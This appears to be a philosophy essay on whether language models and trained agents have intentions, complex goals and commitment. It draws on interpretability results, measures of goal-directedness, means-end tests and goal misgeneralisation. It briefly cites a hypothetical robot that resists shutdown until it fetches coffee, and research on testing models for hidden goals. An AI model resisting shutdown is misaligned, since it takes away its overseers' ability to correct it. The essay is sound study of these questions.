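| Commitment | An intention settles what to do and resists reconsideration | Several rival options stay active together |
| Planning | An intention prompts a search for means and rules out conflicting aims | The evidence is fairly good for rhymes |

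Williams sees the marks as features that a state can have to a greater or lesser degree, and doesn't expect a clear yes or no. According to PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*, the verdict is that the states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ones. The page also lists a paper in which Williams, Rajcic, Søgaard and others argue that some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs.

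Directive function is hard to establish because, on views like Millikan's, a state's history determines its function. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts text that other people wrote and produces none of its own. The "rabbit" feature might therefore steer a line only as a side effect of being useful for prediction. Later training, in which the model does write, could make steering a proper function of the feature. The answer may differ between models, and may also depend on whether the model is still reading the prompt or has begun to write.

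*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes avoiding this problem by deriving functions from what people use a system for. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but on this view forming them was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. Similarly, the "rabbit" feature would have the function of steering the line if that is how it helps the model write the poems people ask for. This account is useful to researchers who want to know why a model fails at its task, but less useful for deciding whether the model has intentions of its own, because the purpose comes from the users.

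### Whether the model has settled on anything

Williams thinks the models do worst on commitment. At the end of the first line, features for "rabbit", "grab it" and "habit" are all active, and all of them influence the next line. The model then gives each possible word a probability, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. In ten runs, it might write "rabbit" seven times and something else the other three. By Bratman's standard, an intention to write "rabbit" would have ruled out the other endings.

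Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people also keep other options open. Someone who intends to catch a train may choose a route to the station that passes a bus stop, so the fallback affects how they carry out the plan. An influence from "habit" is therefore compatible with an intention to write "rabbit".

This is a fair warning against treating every active alternative as a lack of commitment. But someone with a plan B has chosen a plan A, and uses the fallback only if something goes wrong. To show that the model is in the same position, one would have to find a state that puts "rabbit" first and keeps "habit" in reserve. Williams allows that further research might find a state that settles the matter, but suspects the problem lies in how these models work, because biasing the output is enough for what they have to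 do.

The words the model has already written may partly fix its choice of ending. After "His hunger was like a starving", hardly any ending but "rabbit" makes sense. The earlier words then keep the model to its choice, much as a traveller who has bought a ticket can end up making the trip after losing enthusiasm for it. Whether this counts as commitment depends on whether an intention has to be a state inside the system or can partly consist of what the system has already done.

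### Whether models are disposed to act

Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for an inner state to count as a representation: carrying information about the world, affecting behaviour, taking part in sensible reasoning, having a structure that mirrors what it represents, and owing its existence to some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. But they think beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and they regard the evidence for those dispositions as inconclusive.

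The best evidence comes from agents that write software. These agents break a large job into parts, often write out a plan, follow it, and try something else when a test fails. But the user usually sets the goal, and each session may start without memory of the last. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change what a model does, which makes it hard to attribute a single lasting aim to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have such mental states.

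They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, so an agent playing chess today need not care about the poem another agent wrote yesterday. The other is that the varied behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that a model doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply could explain away almost any inconsistency unless someone can test for the hidden goal separately. One way to test for it is to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader and its users want, as Højmark and colleagues did.

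Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for people who think mental states are inner representations than for interpretivists, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model. Researchers who study people have far more behaviour to observe but much less access to what produces it.

### Why inner findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that complete access to a network's internals helps as much as it seems to. Researchers choose which concepts to look for, and in the Othello research the results depended on whether they classified the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". A probe meant to detect truth might instead have detected what most people believe, since the two agree on most sentences in a typical training set.

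Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence. Both states guide action, and researchers could not tell them apart with a probe trained on a list of true and false sentences. They could do so by observing behaviour while changing what is at stake, because acceptance varies with the practical situation, while belief should change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with what a model does across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier text.

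They take an example from research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. Then they watched the fish hunt and realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey disturbs only a small part of the field. When they tried small, local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

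The argument is convincing as advice about method. The "rabbit" feature got its name partly from its effect on the model's output, and researchers know that it matters only because changing it changed the poem. But the argument does not show that a behavioural score is enough. Friedman and Duede think that people can answer many pressing questions about language models while leaving aside whether the models have mental states. That may well be true of whether to trust or deploy a model. But leaving the question aside does not help when two systems behave alike in every conversation and only one has a state like the one Anthropic's researchers changed from "rabbit" to "green".

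## What it takes to intend a complex goal

The states that researchers have found inside networks mostly concern small goals, such as ending a line of verse with "rabbit". A complex goal requires ordered subgoals, with some things done for the sake of others. A mouse might fetch a key to open a door, and open the door to get some cheese. To intend a goal like this, the mouse must be set on getting the cheese and take the other steps because they lead to it. A measure that ignores how the steps depend on one another will miss part of the intention.

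### Why complexity matters to achievement

Some philosophers think that achieving things makes a life better in itself, apart from any pleasure it brings. They need to explain why climbing Everest is worth more than tying a shoelace. In a lecture at Oxford, Thomas Hurka (2024) updated the explanation he gave in his book *Perfectionism* (1993).

Part of Hurka's explanation is that some goals extend further than others. Keeping a tradition alive for later generations involves more people and more time than tying a shoelace. He is fairly confident that extent matters but unsure how much. He thinks the number of other goals a person achieves as means to the main one may matter more. In his illustration, each achieved goal is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal that served as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are worth 7 units. If six of them are means to the seventh, the total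 is 6 + 7 = 13. If four goals are means to two others, two for each, and those two are means to the last, the total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17. Hurka attaches no importance to the exact numbers.

More complex structures are also harder to carry out. There are more places where one failure can ruin the whole project, and the person must have an overall plan, keep track of their place in it, and do things in the right order.

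Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes its product, and that a process is difficult because of the effort it requires. But a process can take enormous effort without being complex. Running a marathon, for example, has a fairly simple structure.

Both philosophers set conditions on the agent's mind. In his previous lecture, Hurka (2024) argued that the person must intend the goal, pursue it competently and succeed, and that the competence must help explain the success. A summary from the University of Oxford places this competence "in the achiever's mind". Suppose someone wants to impress either Jones or Brown, and talks to Jones about art because that is the best way to impress him. Jones is unmoved, but the speaker's tone of voice happens to impress Brown. The speaker pursued the goal competently but reached it by luck,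 so Hurka denies that this success has the full value of an achievement.

Someone pursues a goal competently when they choose one of the available means most likely to achieve it, and choose it for that reason. The chance of success can still be low. A sprinter who is one of three equal favourites in an Olympic final has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, but winning would be an achievement. Hurka adds that the means must have some minimum chance of working, which excludes buying a lottery ticket even though that is the best way to win a lottery.

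The requirement to choose the means for the right reason matters most for measurement. Hurka compares a merely reliable way of forming beliefs to an accurate thermometer, and doubts that the world is much better for containing it. He thinks the same about competence in action. By this standard, a mouse whose reflex takes it to the cheese every time has not achieved anything, even if it scores very high for goal-directedness.

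As Hurka reports Bradford's condition, a competent person has a large share of the justified true beliefs that one could have about the components of the activity. Bradford recognised that this allows an odd case. A chemist who hopes to make a certain drug might carry out three procedures expertly, with no idea that together they produce it. She knows what she is doing at each step, so by Bradford's condition she makes the drug competently. Hurka finds this counterintuitive, and his own condition excludes it because she did not choose the procedures for their chance of producing the drug. His condition seems better for complex goals, because the chemist does not know how the steps lead to her goal.

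### Complex outcomes, routes and intentions

A goal can have a complex outcome, a complex route or a complex intention behind it, and these do not always go together. Hurka points out that a politician can sometimes affect a whole society for decades by casting one vote in Parliament. The outcome is complex but the route is very simple. Standing on top of a particular mountain on a particular day is a much more limited outcome, but it may take months of preparation.

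An intention is complex when the agent pursues some goals for the sake of others. A climber who raises money to hire a guide, and hires the guide to get through an icefall, has a complex intention. A driver who follows forty satnav instructions, thinking only about the next turn, has a simple intention even though the route is complex. A chemist can also have a simple intention when making a drug, even if it takes three difficult procedures.

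An intention can be complex even if the intended outcome never happens. If bad weather stops the climber just below the summit, she still did everything else for the sake of getting there. Hurka would keep the full value of the subgoals she achieved. He might also give the failed main goal half its usual value, because she pursued it competently. In his example, this would reduce the total from 17 units to 13.5.

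### A long corridor and a short plan

MEG, the score for how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices, does not track complexity in any of these senses. Suppose a mouse is in a corridor with cheese twenty squares ahead, and it has exactly twenty moves, each a step forward or back. A single step back would leave it too few moves to reach the cheese, so the only right choice is always to step forward. A mouse that walks straight to the cheese gets the maximum score for twenty choices between two options, which is 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats.

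Another mouse has to pick up a stick, knock a key off a hook with it, pick up the key, unlock a door with the key and go through the door to the cheese. At each step it can do the right thing or nothing. Even if it makes no mistakes, it scores at most 5 ln 2, or about 3.5 nats. This is about a quarter of the corridor mouse's score, although the steps here depend on one another in a much more interesting way.

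The result makes sense if the score measures evidence, because twenty correct choices are less likely to be luck than five. Dividing each score by its maximum would not help, because both mice would then score 1.

Hurka's simple count has a similar flaw, because it values the corridor above the plan. If each of the twenty forward steps counts as a means to getting the cheese, the corridor is worth 20 + 21 = 41 units. The plan has five steps and the cheese, each depending on everything before it, so it is worth 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. Hurka's remedy is to give varied means more value than repetitive ones, such as the many nearly identical movements an assembly line worker makes to earn a day's pay.

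The measure of Orseau and colleagues, which compares goals with input-output rules, is sensitive to the variety of situations. Suppose getting the cheese is the only goal on the list and the rules respond only to what is in front of the mouse. The whole corridor is then a single situation, covered by one rule, "go forward". With the formulas for their grid-world trials, adapted to two options, the mouse's twenty steps have a probability of 1/21 under both the goal and the rules, so the odds are even. The plan involves five different situations, and its steps have a probability of 1/32 under the rules and 1/6 under the goal, so the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of an agent.

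But the odds would be the same for a mouse that took the correct turn at five different-looking junctions in a maze, even if it took no turn for the sake of another. So this measure can detect that a route is varied, but not that the goals behind it are nested.

### When a means scores as high as the end

The comparison between the mouse's scores for the cheese and for an end to hunger comes from a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues about what they call pseudo-terminal goals, which are means that look like ends. The theorem applies when some intermediate variables screen off a target from the system's decisions, so that once someone knows the values of those variables, learning what the system decided would reveal nothing more about the target. The highest score for any utility function that depends on the intermediate variables is then at least as high as the highest score for any that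 depends on the target.

The proof starts with any utility function over the target. Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, and there is cheese behind a door nine times in ten. Going through the door is then worth 0.9 on average and staying outside is worth 0, and these averages define a utility function over the door. Since the mouse's decisions affect the cheese only through the door, every policy has the same expected utility under both functions. The least committed policies are therefore the same, so any prediction that comes from a goal about the cheese also comes from some goal about the door.

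The reverse is not true, so the means can score higher than the end. Suppose a mouse can go through a left door, go through a right door, or stay where it is, and each door has cheese behind it nine times in ten. A mouse that wants only cheese might always use the left door out of habit. For the goal of getting cheese, the least committed policy uses each door half the time, and the mouse scores ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41 nats. For the goal of going through the left door, it scores ln 3, or 1.10 nats. An investigator who assumed that the highest-scoring goal was the end would conclude that the mouse cared about the left door.

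The theorem does not apply when different circumstances call for different means. In the original grid, a mouse that always gets the cheese ends up on each side equally often, so no goal that concerns only its position predicts its moves better than chance. The mouse scores zero for its position and 0.69 for the cheese, so MEG separates the two goals here. Similarly, a robot that goes left or right as instructed scores zero for its position alone. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the target variables for such systems.

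An investigator can tell a means from an end by changing the circumstances so that the usual means no longer serves the end.

### A key, a door and some cheese

Causal tests make such changes deliberately. Suppose a mouse fetches a key, unlocks a door and goes through it to some cheese. If each step is a yes-or-no choice, the mouse scores 0.69 for having the key, 1.39 for an open door and 2.08 for the cheese. The scores rise because each outcome depends on one more choice than the last. They do not show that the cheese is the mouse's ultimate goal, because a mouse with other ultimate goals and the same policy would get the same scores.

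If the key is only a means, the mouse should stop fetching the key when it no longer needs it. The table compares three mice that behave identically until the experimenter changes something. One wants only cheese, another also likes having keys, and the third repeats the steps it has learned.

| What the experimenter does | Wants only cheese | Also likes keys | Repeats a routine |
|---|---|---|---|
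| Nothing | Key, door, cheese | Key, door, cheese | Key, door, cheese |
| Gives it the cheese | Does nothing | Fetches the key | Key, door |
| Leaves the door open | Goes straight to the cheese | Key, then cheese | Key, door, cheese |
| Gives it the key | Door, then cheese | Door, then cheese | Looks for the key in its usual place |

Giving the mouse the cheese removes its reason for the other steps, whereas giving it the key removes only its reason for fetching the key. This asymmetry is the best behavioural sign of which goal serves the other. It could matter in practice for systems like the coffee robot imagined by Ward and colleagues, which resists being switched off before it has fetched the coffee. Once someone else brings the coffee, the robot should stop resisting if staying on was only a means, but keep resisting if it wanted to stay on as an end in itself.

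Kenton and colleagues use a slightly different test. To find out whether an agent cares about something for its own sake, they cut it off from its effects, then check whether the agent still adapts to changes in how it is brought about. Suppose a mouse can reach cheese by opening a door with either a red key or a blue key, and the experimenter changes which one fits the lock. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch keys. Now the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to appear whether the door is open or shut. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop caring which key fits, but one that likes open doors will still switch.

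These tests work only if the mouse knows what has changed and the unnecessary steps take effort. If fetching the key is effortless, a mouse that wants only cheese may fetch it anyway. The language model that sometimes collected a useless key may have done so from habit, not because it wanted keys.

In Ward and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 steered a user to say first "monkey" and then "banana", but this covers only half of the means-end test. GPT-4 would behave this way if "monkey" was a means to "banana", but also if its goal was to have the user say both words in that order. A better test would have had the user say "banana" at the start, then checked whether GPT-4 still tried to get "monkey". The researchers also asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, which described "monkey" as a step towards its goal, but the prompt had already stated the order.

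Their formal definition also covers only a single decision, which for a longer task is the choice of a whole policy. They suggest that this captures commitment, because choosing a policy settles what the agent will do later. But an agent that works out each move afresh, without the kind of commitment Bratman describes, can have the same policy as one that committed to a plan at the start.

A system can pass the means-end test with very little inside it. The following rule produces everything in the table's column for the mouse that wants only cheese:

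1. If you have the cheese, stop.
2. Otherwise, if the door is open, go through it and take the cheese.
3. Otherwise, if you have the key, unlock the door.
4. Otherwise, fetch the key.

Longer plans don't rule this out, because the rule grows by only one line for each added step. A five-step plan has 32 combinations of steps that the experimenter could complete in advance, but the rule doesn't have to list them.

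The rule would fail if the experimenter offered a new route, such as an open window with a box under it. A mouse that wants the cheese and can work out how to climb in may leave the key alone, while the mouse with the rule would still fetch it. Someone could extend the rule to cover windows, but the experimenter could then offer a tunnel. Using a route that nobody wrote a rule for is therefore better evidence of a complex intention than dropping a step that has become useless. For a trained system, the experimenter also needs to know which routes appeared in training.

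### Whose goal a trained system pursues

Even if a system's behaviour has the right structure, the complex goal may belong to someone else. In the video game CoinRun, the program's behaviour matched both the designers' goal and the training reward until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

The means-end test can give different answers for the designers, the training process and the finished program. If coins became worthless, the designers would probably abandon the project or choose another reward. A training process with a new reward would produce a different program. The finished program would carry on as before, since nothing in the game would look different. For this sort of reason, Kenton and colleagues count training processes as agents but usually not the policies they produce. An experimenter can test the program by changing a level of the game, or test the training process by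 changing the reward and retraining.

The goal can still belong to the program rather than to the process that trained it. If a finished program leaves the key behind whenever it sees an open door, something in the program causes that behaviour during the game. Training explains how the program came to work that way. Evolution and upbringing similarly help to explain why people want what they want, but few people would say that a climber's plan belongs to her parents.

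Hurka's conditions help to divide the credit between the designers and the program. The designers intend the program to succeed, and they choose a training method because it is likely to work. But they usually don't know which route the program will take through a particular level, so they do not choose its individual steps. The program takes those steps, perhaps without representing what they are for. The designers may therefore have the main goal while the program has the subgoals, with nobody having the complete plan.

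Hurka finds extra value in cooperative work when people intend what they do partly as a contribution to the larger goal. A bricklayer who knows that the wall is for a hospital can intend to help build the hospital, while one who knows only where the bricks go contributes just as much without intending to. A trained system could likewise be essential to a complex project but know only its own task, and so not intend to contribute to the project.

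The answer can also change with how finely the investigator divides the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring and an actor chooses an action. In their model, the actor's only goal is to choose the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward.

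By the causal test, the actor and the critic are two agents with different goals, and neither has the goal of getting as much reward as possible. If the critic's ratings stay fixed, the actor won't respond to a change in how the world works. The critic will respond, but only to keep its predictions accurate. Yet a simpler model that treats the whole system as one agent shows that it acts to change the world and gain reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, so the whole system has the goal of gaining reward even though neither part does. This helps the interpretivist, because a search for goals in one component can miss a goal that the whole system pursues.

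### Whether a system must represent the plan

Nobody has every step of a complex plan in mind at once. A couple who intend to build a house have not decided where each nail will go, and they may not yet have chosen a roof. If intending a complex goal required an inner copy of the whole plan, almost nobody would intend one. An interpretivist can say that the couple's intention consists in the pattern of their behaviour over months. They save money, look at land and turn down holidays, and they would stop if they inherited a house they liked. Someone who predicts all this by supposing that they intend to build a house has found a real pattern. If a machine also dropped useless steps and found new ways to reach its goal, an interpretivist would say that it intended the goal, whether or not it had an inner plan.

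A defender of inner states can accept that plans are partial and still ask what makes the behaviour coherent. Hurka's remark that people must keep track of their place in a plan suggests part of an answer. Suppose the mouse crosses the same square on its way to pick up the key and again on its way back, and everything it can see and feel is the same both times. It has to turn one way the first time and the other way the second. It can do this reliably only if something inside it differs between the two crossings.

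A system can keep its place in a sequence without representing what the sequence is for. A simple washing machine fills, washes, rinses and spins in the right order, and it records which stage it has reached, but it would do the same with clothes that were already clean. The machine would rinse *for the sake of* clean clothes only if a state that represents clean clothes helped explain why it rinses.

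This suggests a requirement between the two extremes. To intend a complex goal, a system should represent the end and use that representation to choose its means, but it can work out most of the means later. The couple meet this requirement long before they choose a roof. The chemist does not, because her idea of the drug does not guide her choice of procedures. The mouse with the four-line rule doesn't seem to meet it either, since the order of its steps is built in and no separate state represents having the cheese.

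An interpretivist could object that this makes intention depend too much on how a creature is built. If the four-line mouse never met a window or a tunnel, it would get its cheese just as well as a mouse that planned, and it might seem unfair to deny it the intention because of situations that never arise. The objection has some force for simple creatures in stable surroundings, but less for complex goals, because long projects rarely go as expected and a person who didn't understand what the steps were for would soon get stuck.

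Researchers could also look for evidence of this requirement inside a network. If they changed the state that represents the end, the system should choose different means at every level. A mouse that now wanted the water behind the blue door should leave the red key and fetch the blue one, without anyone changing its separate dispositions towards keys. The experiment with planned rhymes came close to this on a very small scale, because changing the last word also changed the words leading up to it. To make a convincing case for a longer plan, researchers would have to change the aim and follow the effects through several levels of subgoals.
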